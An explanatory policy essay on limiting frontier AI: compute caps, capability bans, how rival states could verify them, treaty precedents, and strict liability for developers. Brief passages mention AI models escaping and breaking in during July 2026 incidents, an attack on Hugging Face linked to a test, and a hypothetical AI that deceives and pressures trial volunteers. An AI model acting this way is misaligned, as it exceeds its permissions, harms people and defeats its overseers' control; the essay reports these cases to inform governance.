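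Data may be an even bigger gap. If Ho is right that better data drives much of the progress, a ban on research into algorithms would leave much of that progress untouched. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, according to Ho. In much of the industry's data work, experts write problems with worked solutions. To stop this, a government would have to ban paying people to write certain kinds of exercises, which is very different from banning weapons research.

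There are practical objections too. Researchers could move to a country that hasn't joined, and countries with secret programmes might not admit inspectors. Nobody can withdraw papers that are already public, and some of their ideas may turn out to matter only when tried at a larger scale. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse the power to track scientists, but think a private company in sole control of a superintelligence would be worse.

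How much algorithmic progress matters depends on how long the pause has to last. A one-year cap with a hundredfold margin would hold without any limits on research, even if algorithms became 60 times more efficient each year. A cap meant to last for decades would fail without such limits at any of the three main estimates. If Gundlach's slower figure is right, governments might have a decade to find out whether they need the limits at all. MIRI would reply that governments can't wait to see which figure is right, because they can't take back an idea once it is published.

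### When AI does the research

All these estimates come from periods when people did most of the research. AI that could do that research itself would probably raise g more than anything else.

METR found that AI had nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic. If the pace of algorithmic progress also doubled, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would become ninefold, and Aguirre's cap would last 2.1 years instead of 4.2. This is only an illustration, since METR measured how fast the models improved, not how much compute they needed.

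Full automation of AI research could make a cap fail much sooner. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, considers a loop in which AI improves its own software on existing chips. If the loop kept accelerating, limits on hardware would no longer hold AI back. Ho thinks a shortage of compute for training would probably slow the loop, but he still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would bring five orders of magnitude of progress in a year. At that rate, a cap with a hundredfold margin would last less than five months.

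Automating AI research would also defeat limits on research by people. Barnett points out that governments can track a few thousand scientists and interview them about their work, but that this accomplishes little if a model can do the same work on a company's own chips. A lasting compute cap therefore needs a rule against automated AI research, similar to ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs, and the rule would be hard to define for the same reasons. If the cap had a hundredfold margin, a loose definition could be tolerable for a while, because AI that only helps researchers with tasks like typing would make the cap fail sooner but not immediately.

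### More capability from the same training run

A developer can also gain capability without training more efficiently, most easily by letting the model compute for longer when it answers. Ho reports that the first reasoning models did about as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute. If algorithms otherwise improve at a steady rate, a jump of that size halves the number of years a hundredfold margin lasts.

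Aguirre's cap on running speed is meant for this, and his cap on total computation also counts the computation used to produce an answer. But both limits are high. A model working on one problem for a week on a thousand H100s would run at a hundredth of the permitted speed and use about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the cap on total computation. The speed limit would stop a vast system from thinking very fast, but it would not prevent most of the gains that companies now get from reasoning. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might need clusters so large that governments would already be monitoring them, though inspectors would then have to look at what the models were doing.

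Aguirre's accounting deals with distillation much better, because it includes the larger model's training. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities while using 3% of the compute that had gone into training the larger one. By Aguirre's count, its developers would have saved no compute. Scher's figures generally leave out the larger model's compute, so some of the progress they show wouldn't help anyone stay under Aguirre's cap. Distillation can't usually produce a model better than the one it learns from, so its main danger is that it spreads abilities that someone has already created. Aguirre's accounting may be hard to enforce, though. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that companies reported themselves, and had no independent way to check whether a company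 had used distillation to get around a threshold.

Counting compute is less effective at limiting improvements to an existing model. Under Aguirre's rule, a developer who starts from a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP can use another 5 × 10^26 FLOP before reaching the cap, but may need very little of it. Ho cites an estimate that a single improvement after pre-training is usually equivalent to training with five to 30 times more compute, and many of these improvements use almost no compute. MIRI's cap on further training of existing models would stop long reinforcement learning runs, but it wouldn't stop someone from giving the model better tools or instructions.

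Finally, a developer could split one large run among many small sites. Sixteen H100s, MIRI's limit for an unmonitored site, would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A hundred such sites, with about $50 million of chips in total, could do it in a little over a week if they worked together perfectly. They would be slower in practice because they have to keep exchanging updates over the internet, but AI companies and smaller groups are publishing ways to reduce that traffic. Aguirre counts all the computation in a run wherever it happens, so the combined run would be illegal if it passed his cap, but this accounting wouldn't help anyone notice the run. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, allowing only smaller ones, or having internet providers look for suspicious patterns of traffic.

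### Whether a capability ban lasts longer

A ban on superintelligence does not depend on a compute threshold, so it does not go out of date as algorithms improve. A system that is illegal today will still be illegal when someone can train it with a thousandth of the compute. This is an advantage over a cap, and it is why ControlAI wants its bans to apply below its licensing thresholds.

What changes is the number of people who could break the ban. An H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year and cost about $31,000 in 2025. If a banned system would take 10^29 FLOP today, a developer who wanted to train it in a year would need more than three million chips, at a cost of about $100 billion. Very few companies or governments could do that. As methods improve, the price falls:

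| Chips for a year-long run | Cost of the chips | Reached at g = 3 | At g = 6 | At g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | $1 billion | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 320 | $10 million | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 | $100,000 | 12.6 years | 7.7 years | 3.4 years |

The last row is the least certain. In 2024, Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence that developers could make extremely small models match much larger ones by combining every known improvement. But cheaper chips would make all these dates earlier.

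Even the middle row would change the regulator's job. At first, it would have to watch only a few companies, which it could threaten with the loss of billions of dollars. Several years later, it would have to watch every well-funded start-up and many universities, without knowing which of them was trying. ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs would delay this by keeping g from rising. But people would still improve their methods, and they achieved the historical gain of three times a year with very little help from AI.

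By then, ControlAI's training licence would no longer help either unless the regulator had lowered its threshold, because a year-long run on 320 chips uses only about 10^25 FLOP.

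## What rival states could verify

Before the United States or China accepted a compute cap or a capability ban, it would want some way to check that the other was obeying it. A US regulator can search the offices of an American company it suspects of breaking the law and question its staff, but neither government can do that to a laboratory in the other country. IFP observes that in nuclear arms control, governments often needed a way to check compliance before they would sign anything.

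Under a compute cap, an American inspector in a Chinese data centre with 20,000 AI chips would have to find out whether the chips are training a model and how much computation the run has used. She would also need some assurance that China has no undeclared data centres. Under a ban on AI improving AI, she would have to find out what the chips are being used for. Even if they are only running an old, legal model, she would need to know whether it is answering customers' questions or designing its successor.

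### Tracing new chips and finding old ones

Ansari sorted 20 ways hardware could help enforce AI rules into four grades of readiness. "Currently deployable" tools already exist, "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research, those that need R&D lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are only ideas. A national regulator could do much of its job with tools that exist or soon could, but a treaty between rivals would also need things like tamper-resistant compute counters, which no one has built.

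Tracing new chips is probably the easiest step. Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factories that make its processor and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to a declared data centre. Governments would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell AI chips from the phone chips that the same factories make, because AI chips have much more fast memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices.

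Some tools for verifying compute caps already exist. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chip-making machines, and analysts can use customs records to spot suspicious shipments. A registry could also give every AI chip an identity and record its movements, and Ansari rates this option as near-term.

Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, but only while few factories make them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation. Each country that builds its own factories adds sites to inspect and another government that has to agree to inspection. Analysts whom Ansari cites disagree about whether China's chip makers are still generations behind or close to catching up. Barnett would restrict sales of chip-making machines so that factories stay in countries likely to accept inspection.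 These restrictions could backfire, though. Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own innovation.

Finding the chips that already exist is harder. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. But it matched only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips to specific buildings. Epoch AI was looking for large sites in public sources, so governments with tax records and intelligence agencies could do better.

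They might have to do very much better. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than on their share of the total. Suppose governments found 99% of the 20.2 million, and that each chip is about as fast as an H100. In a year, the missing 1% could perform

202,000 chips × 3 × 10^22 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10^27 FLOP,

enough for six training runs at Aguirre's cap or 6,000 at MIRI's. The missing chips would probably belong to many owners who couldn't easily combine them, which matters more for Aguirre's cap than for MIRI's, since a run at MIRI's limit needs so few.

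Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about three years to reach Aguirre's cap, but only a little over a day to reach MIRI's. Satellites can therefore only supplement sales records, informants and police work in verifying MIRI's cap.

Barnett names two gaps in those other sources. Smuggled chips may leave no sales records. Governments may also keep AI chips at military sites that are closed to foreigners, and even a government that has honestly declared everything would have trouble proving that such a site has none. He suggests that satellite images, the capacity of a site's power lines and chip suppliers' records could settle some of these doubts without a visit. MIRI's draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, though MIRI acknowledges that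 other members might see this as unfair.

*How to Catch a GPU* notes that if governments track all new chips from the start, they have to find the existing ones only once.

### Gathering the chips in known places

MIRI's draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and put it in a declared facility. The country would then submit a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors might need to be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an international airport. Scher and colleagues also suggest a staged version, in which countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30.

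Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, seven include a register of chip locations, but only MIRI's would gather the chips together. Under that proposal, large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but a university with 40 chips in a basement might have to move them to a larger site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Gathering the chips would save inspectors a lot of travel and make it easier to switch the chips off if a country broke the agreement.

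Software could help confirm that a registered chip hasn't moved. A server sends the chip a question, the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two thousandths of a second must come from a chip less than 300 kilometres away. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and rates the method as near-term. Barnett wants governments to require always-on location checks in the next generation of chips.

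### Telling training from inference

Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times, and a chip's current rises and falls with each cycle. A chip answering users' questions produces a different pattern. Cloud companies already record how much power, memory and network capacity their customers use. Ansari describes software that used such records to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, and considers it deployable where the data centre's owner cooperates.

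A rival government wouldn't want to depend on the owner's records, so researchers have begun taking measurements from outside the chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a separate power meter can detect training inside work the operator has declared to be inference.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The detection software learned only what permitted work looks like (reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle) and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had inserted into permitted work, half within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

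As recently as April, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, so this is real progress. But at Kimpson's rate, an inspector with a probe on each of 10,000 chips would get

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour.

A single alarm is a poor basis for an estimate, but a large training run should set off many probes at once, so the inspector could look for clusters of alarms. She would also need recordings of every permitted kind of work. When Kimpson's recordings covered only a model writing answers, the monitor raised an alarm for almost all the time the chip sat idle. A data centre would therefore need new recordings before it launched a new permitted service. The experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adapts to the monitor. The probe is an ordinary commercial instrument,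 but the detection method has only been shown to work in a laboratory.

Inspectors could also check what operators say their chips are doing. MIRI's draft would have operators declare this work, and officials would rerun some of it to see whether they got the same result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a check on the data that enters and leaves a data centre. The inspector's equipment turns the traffic into hashes and records the time of each. A hash is a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if they change. If the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for exactly this traffic, the inspector can be satisfied that the chips did nothing else.

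Enforcing the cap itself also requires a count of operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but its designers meant them for debugging, and a treaty needs counters that the chip's owner can't alter. Ansari reports an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to be useful. If chip makers started in January 2027, inspectors could start relying on the counters between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari expects that at some point between about 2032 and 2036, chip-making will have spread so widely that governments can no longer insist on such features. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, and think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years once the technology works, provided governments already know where the chips are.

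Until then, governments would have to rely on cruder methods. Training needs far more communication between chips than inference does, at least with 2025 methods, so inspectors could require slow network cables that allow only inference. They could also live on site and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors at nuclear sites, and has put more than 23,000 seals on equipment and material. If inspectors still couldn't rule out forbidden training, MIRI's draft would make the operator switch the chips off and let officials confirm that they stay off.

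| Step | Available in 2026 | Prototype or near-term | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace new chips | Export controls, customs records | Registry of AI chips | Treaty inspectors at every stage of production |
| Find existing chips | Satellite images, sales records, intelligence | Nothing that reliably finds small clusters | International search for every cluster above 16 H100s |
| Register and gather clusters | Declarations, site visits | Software that checks a chip's location | Compulsory move to monitored data centres |
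| Tell training from inference | Software that uses a cooperative owner's records | Software that uses outside measurements of current or power, slower network cables | Chips with built-in limits on networking |
| Count the compute | Company reports, cloud billing records | Nothing a rival could trust | Tamper-resistant counters, cryptographic proof of training |
| Inspect | Visits, cameras, seals | Chips that certify which software they run | Off-switches that several governments control together |

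Rival states could therefore verify a cap now, but mostly by sending people to watch buildings. Verification would be cheaper and more acceptable if the devices in the third column worked at the scale of a data centre.

### What a ban would require inspectors to see

Verifying a capability ban requires knowing what a model is being used for, not just that a chip is running inference. Suppose a company uses 5,000 chips to run a permitted model, which answers customers' tax questions on Monday and plans experiments for developing its replacement on Tuesday. The model writes text on both days, and a probe that measures the chips' electrical current can't show what the text is about, so an inspector would have to read it.

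Many AI companies already monitor how customers use their models, for instance to catch people who want help with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues don't know whether this monitoring is comprehensive. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, and they expect the second task to get harder as models improve.

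Even a complete record of a model's text might not show whether AI was improving AI. If the law let AI write code but not choose experiments, an inspector would need to know whether a person or an AI came up with each experiment. The inspector would have to read laboratory records, code and engineers' messages, which contain most of a company's valuable secrets. A Chinese official verifying a ban by reading OpenAI's plans for its next model would also be gathering useful intelligence.

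Barnett mentions a less intrusive option, checking that chips run only approved models. An inspector could compare a hash of a model's parameters with an official list, without reading anyone's questions. This would work well if no approved model could do the forbidden thing, whatever a user asked. It would work badly for restricting AI research, because the assistants programmers use every day can also help build better models. Officials would have to either approve those assistants and monitor how people used them, or take away a tool that much of the software industry depends on.

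Inspectors would also have to find out what researchers were working on. MIRI's draft suggests that American and Chinese officials interview people who have worked on restricted topics, with the interviewee's own government present to prevent misconduct. Officials would track where these people worked, and auditors from both countries would be based in selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

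The interviews wouldn't take many officials. Interviewing 5,000 people twice a year for two hours each would take 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time interviewers. Interviewing 70,000 people would take about 165. The system would still be hard to accept because scientists would have to account to a foreign government for their work and their jobs. It would also produce weak evidence, since an interviewer can more easily learn that a researcher has changed employers than what she is thinking about. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects that use many people and chips, but not necessarily a few researchers trying a different approach to AI on ordinary computers.

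In 1994 the International Science and Technology Center began to fund peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, partly so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. Governments could do the same for AI researchers who lost their jobs under a treaty, although AI researchers would be much more expensive to fund.

A ban on AI improving AI needs these checks from the first day. MIRI's cap would need them too, because the agreement also restricts research, but Aguirre's cap wouldn't.

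Governments would also have to track chips under a capability ban. Once a dangerous model exists, they have to control even the small clusters that could run it, since no country can prove to a rival that it has deleted all its copies. If one copy needs eight chips, the 16 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored could run two. Inspectors would have to lower that limit and then check what universities, hospitals and small firms were doing with their machines, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult. A cap would have the same problem if someone had already trained a dangerous model, but it would give inspectors a chance to stop the training.

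### Surveillance and privacy

Some critics reject the comparison between AI chips and uranium on which many of these plans rest. Uranium has few uses, and the main peaceful one is generating electricity. Inspectors can monitor a power station without monitoring its customers. AI chips are general-purpose, and the same chip may process a patient's scans and a newspaper's unpublished story, and run an experiment on a new model. The critics argue that officials can't separate the risky work from the rest without looking at all of it. Whoever ran such a system would have great power over everyone who used computers, and a government could abuse that power to silence its opponents.

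Ansari thinks that stronger checks raise worse political objections, and that better engineering alone can't remove them. He describes perfect privacy and perfect verification as "fundamentally in tension". He also expects countries that import chips to resist any device that would let the United States switch the chips off remotely. Some engineers have proposed chips that need permission from several governments, but nobody has produced a detailed design.

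The objection is strongest against a capability ban. A cap only requires officials to know whether chips are training a model and how much compute they have used, and a current probe can help with this without seeing any data. IFP describes four kinds of privacy-preserving check, all of them immature:

- meters in the data centre that record power use, and send nothing sensitive out of the building;
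- secure areas inside chips that can certify what the chip ran without showing the data to anyone;
- spot checks, in which a computer automatically reruns a small sample of the work and reports only whether it matched;
- an AI inspector that reads a company's records, reports whether there was a breach, and then has its memory wiped.

Nvidia already sells chips with secure areas, but Ansari found that these areas could certify only work on a single chip, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Meters are further along, as Kimpson's experiment shows. Meters and spot checks together might let a country prove that it was complying with a cap without revealing much about its citizens.

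These methods would be much less useful for verifying a ban. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly does not address whether declared work complies with the rules, which is the main question under a ban on AI improving AI. Of IFP's four checks, only the AI inspector could answer that question while keeping the records secret. But both governments would have to trust its judgement, and it would have to apply a definition of self-improvement that people haven't yet agreed on. If it reported a breach and then deleted the evidence, the accused country could deny the charge.

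By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. Equipment is also expensive, since one advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. IFP wants the US government and industry to build test sites, offer prizes and eventually construct a data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify. Without such progress, governments that wanted a reliable agreement would have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. Verifying that a data centre has no power is much easier than verifying that it does only safe research, so a government that waited for a narrow rule might be able to enforce only a broad one.

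### The evidence from two treaties

Supporters of a cap often cite the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks. It limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, so each had to give up more than 4,000 warheads. The two governments exchanged the coordinates and site plans of their weapons, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

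Under START's counting rules, a bomber without long-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Both sides accepted this imperfect measure of danger because they could check it. A FLOP limit is a similar compromise. Barnett also sees START as evidence that states with deep distrust of each other may still accept intrusive inspection when they fear the alternative more.

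START is an imperfect model for an AI treaty. Intercontinental missiles had one purpose and no private owners, whereas AI chips belong mostly to companies that use them for ordinary business. Inspectors could watch a missile being cut up and know that it was gone, but a copy of a deleted model may survive on a portable drive. Ten hidden warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with 6,000 each, while according to MIRI a single hidden superintelligence could kill everyone. An AI treaty would therefore need to catch smaller violations than START did, using newer tools.

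Inspections also continue only while both sides allow them. Under New START, the treaty that followed in 2011, inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, is closer to a capability ban. It forbids countries from developing or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, so whether it is breaking the rules can depend on what its staff intend. The convention created no inspectorate. A country that suspected another of a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

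The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies doubted this, but the United States had no right to inspect the plant. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992, after a defector described it to the British. Countries later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories. An AI company would probably raise the same objection to inspectors who wanted to read its research plans.

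The record of the Biological Weapons Convention is good evidence that rivals can't rely on a ban that is defined by purpose and has no inspections. It is weaker evidence about a ban with inspectors, because the convention never had any. Biological weapons are also harder to control than AI training in one respect: a small laboratory can grow anthrax with common equipment, while a company that wants to train a leading model needs thousands of chips from a handful of factories. Once the model exists, though, anyone with a copy can easily make more, as with anthrax.

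The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a better guide to how an inspected ban might work. It also defines weapons partly by purpose, but it requires countries to declare their facilities and admit inspectors. Governments have declared 97 production plants, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The treaty lists the chemicals that matter most and sets stricter rules for the more dangerous ones. Before a ban on AI self-improvement could be inspected in the same way, governments would have to agree on a list of the models and kinds of research it covers. They would then have to update that list as fast as the research changed.

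## Strict liability for AI that is autonomous, general and intelligent at once

Governments could let companies build what they like and make them pay for the damage, instead of keeping such a list up to date. Aguirre proposes this for AGI, alongside his compute caps. Like a capability ban, his rule applies to systems because of their properties, but the rule itself doesn't forbid anything.

He sees strict liability mainly as a way to act quickly. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. Companies are already liable for some of the harm they do, so a legislature could increase that liability for the most dangerous systems without first creating a regulator or settling detailed standards.

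### Paying without fault

In most American lawsuits over an accident, the injured person has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, illustrates the limits of this rule in *Your AI Breaks It?* with a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI company had run the usual tests before releasing a model, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all.

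Under strict liability, someone is liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. A person who blasts with dynamite must pay for the neighbour's broken windows, and a tiger's owner must pay if it bites someone.

Aguirre would treat building or running a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, the legal term for things like blasting. These three properties determine his risk tiers. Under the proposal in the appendices to Keep the Future Human (*Compute accounting technical details*), the developer and operator would be strictly liable for any harm the system or its outputs cause.

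The responsible companies' liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Suppose one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it into a trading agent, and a third runs the agent, which loses $3 billion of other people's savings. If the second and third companies have only $100 million between them, the victims can collect the remaining $2.9 billion from the company that trained the model. Aguirre wants this because many companies contribute to an AI system, and outsiders can't easily tell whose mistake caused the harm.

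He expects lawsuits to take years and end in payouts too small to matter to the largest companies. Executives and board members would therefore be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Personal liability would still depend on fault, so an executive whose company caused harm despite taking care would not be liable. Judges could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public, which comes closer to a ban.

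### Five safe harbours

A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that its system qualified for one of five exemptions, or safe harbours. For four of them, it would have to write a safety case and get it approved by a government agency or an accredited auditor. For the exemption based on compute, it would only need to supply credible estimates of the training compute and the maximum running speed. Aguirre would set the thresholds for this exemption at least ten times below his caps, at no more than 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for running.

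The table applies the exemptions to GPT-4 as a chatbot, to the protein-folding model AlphaFold, and to a leading coding agent of 2026:

| Safe harbour | GPT-4 as a chatbot | AlphaFold | Coding agent of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: below human experts at its intended tasks | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Narrow: built for a fixed, limited set of tasks | No | Yes | No |
| Passive: can do little without a person, even after modest changes | Arguable | Yes | No |
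| Guaranteed safe, or negligible expected harm | Hard to show | Probably | No |
| Small: at least ten times below the caps | Yes, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Probably not |

It is doubtful that GPT-4 counts as passive, because within weeks of its release in 2023, hobbyists had written software that let it pursue a goal over many steps. It did this badly, but the test is what a system can do after modest changes. GPT-4 wouldn't need this exemption anyway, since it qualifies for another and only one is required.

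The coding agent would probably get none. Its maker could call it narrow because it sells the agent only to programmers, but the model inside it can also discuss law and chemistry, and an agent that writes and runs its own programs can do most of what a computer can do. The escapes of July 2026 would also make it hard to argue that the expected harm was negligible.

The compute exemption is the weakest of the five. A model trained with as little compute as DeepSeek-V3 could have all three dangerous properties, yet its developer could avoid strict liability by estimating its compute, without making a safety case. Aguirre's method of counting compute would put the model over the threshold only if the developer had distilled it from a much larger one, so legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, as they would with a compute cap.

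### Dynamite and nuclear power

Judges, not legislatures, developed the American law on abnormally dangerous activities. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises such law in its Restatements, which courts often follow. Its second Restatement of Torts lists six factors for judges to weigh: how likely harm is, how bad it would be, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how unusual the activity is, whether it suits the place where it happens, and whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

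AI fits some factors on this list better than others. The possible harm is very great, but location matters little for software, and many judges would consider AI valuable. A claim could also fail if reasonable care would have prevented the harm. In 1990, a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical company strictly liable after a toxic liquid leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak. A court might likewise treat the misunderstanding behind the break-ins by Anthropic's models as ordinary carelessness.

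The third Restatement (2010) reduces the list to two requirements. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors", and it must not be in common use. Training a leading model is rare, but the commentary treats supplying electricity as common even if only one company does it, because the wires are everywhere. An AI company could similarly argue that its activity is common because chatbots are widely used.

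Strict liability is also limited to harm from the danger that makes an activity abnormal. If a crate of dynamite falls on someone's foot without exploding, the usual rules apply. Aguirre would extend strict liability to any harm from an AGI, including libel.

A legislature can settle most of these questions by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would do this for general-purpose models that could cause a catastrophe, if the developer has used more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run. That is also the highest threshold Aguirre would allow for his compute exemption. Unlike his regime, the bill doesn't require a model to be autonomous or let a developer avoid strict liability with a safety case. A company also couldn't defend itself by saying the model acted on its own.

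But the bill applies only after 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The July attack on Hugging Face, which did minimal damage, would probably not qualify.

Nuclear power is another precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy insurance and share the cost of a serious accident, but their total liability is capped, now at roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for damage beyond the cap. Operators also give up most of their legal defences in a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove fault.

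Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung suggested the Price-Anderson Act as a possible model for AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees. He argues that the Act's limit on liability makes sense if the main purpose is to compensate victims, but that it removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. He also argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but no one knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He thinks the only rule that could ensure safety is a global ban on models beyond a certain level of capability.

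### Weil's case for liability

Weil would nevertheless make liability the centre of AI policy. He argues that a company that trains a dangerous model gets the profits, while much of the risk falls on strangers. Governments can tax a power station's carbon emissions by the tonne, because each tonne does about the same harm wherever it comes from. They can't easily tax AI risk this way, since nobody can measure how much a given decision in a laboratory adds to it. But if an AI system injures someone, investigators can often trace the injury to the system, and the developer can pay then.

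He also thinks the companies know far more about their models than regulators do. A rule can make them follow established safety practices, but those practices may not be good enough. A company that expects to pay for every injury has a reason to look for better methods, or to keep the model off the market until someone finds them. Negligence law would give it much less reason, because following the usual practice is normally enough of a defence.

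Critics worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil replies that it would do so only when the expected harm came close to the expected benefit, which is when society should want developers to hesitate. If AI also brings benefits that its makers can't charge for, he would subsidise those benefits directly rather than let companies impose risks on other people for free.

All this assumes that the company can pay.

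### The firm that cannot pay

Suppose that an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is

0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion.

If the developer would be bankrupt after paying $100 billion, its own expected loss is only

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion.

Now suppose a three-month delay for safety work would cost the company $2 billion and cut the risk to 0.2%. The delay would prevent $4 billion in expected harm but save the company only $800 million, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't wait. It would have the same financial reason to wait whether the damage was $500 billion or $1 trillion.

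Weil would charge companies for the risk of catastrophe when their AI causes a smaller harm. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers, deceives and pressures people into joining. The drug harms 100 of them, at $100,000 each, so the company owes $10 million in ordinary damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add that $2 billion as punitive damages, which comes to $20 million for each victim.

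The award would probably also need to account for risky deployments that never lead to a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, a $2 billion award would mean companies expect to pay only $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be $20 billion.

The method therefore depends on how often a near miss, or "warning shot", comes before a catastrophe. In the earlier example, the company faces $4 billion less in expected losses than it should. If the chance of a warning shot is 10%, an award of $40 billion makes up the difference. If it is 4%, the award has to be $100 billion, which is everything the company has, and if it is any lower, the company can't pay a large enough award. Weil accepts this limit. By his rule of thumb, if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times what a company can insure, but if there are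 only ten, they probably can't deter the worst risks.

The July attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. If a jury decided that OpenAI's test had carried a 0.1% chance of $500 billion in damage, the award would be $500 million, enough for other companies to notice. But nobody knows the right percentage, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of 100. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed.

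American law would have to change before courts could award the punitive damages Weil proposes. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer paper, courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. The US Supreme Court has also said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example would be 200 times. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make these changes.

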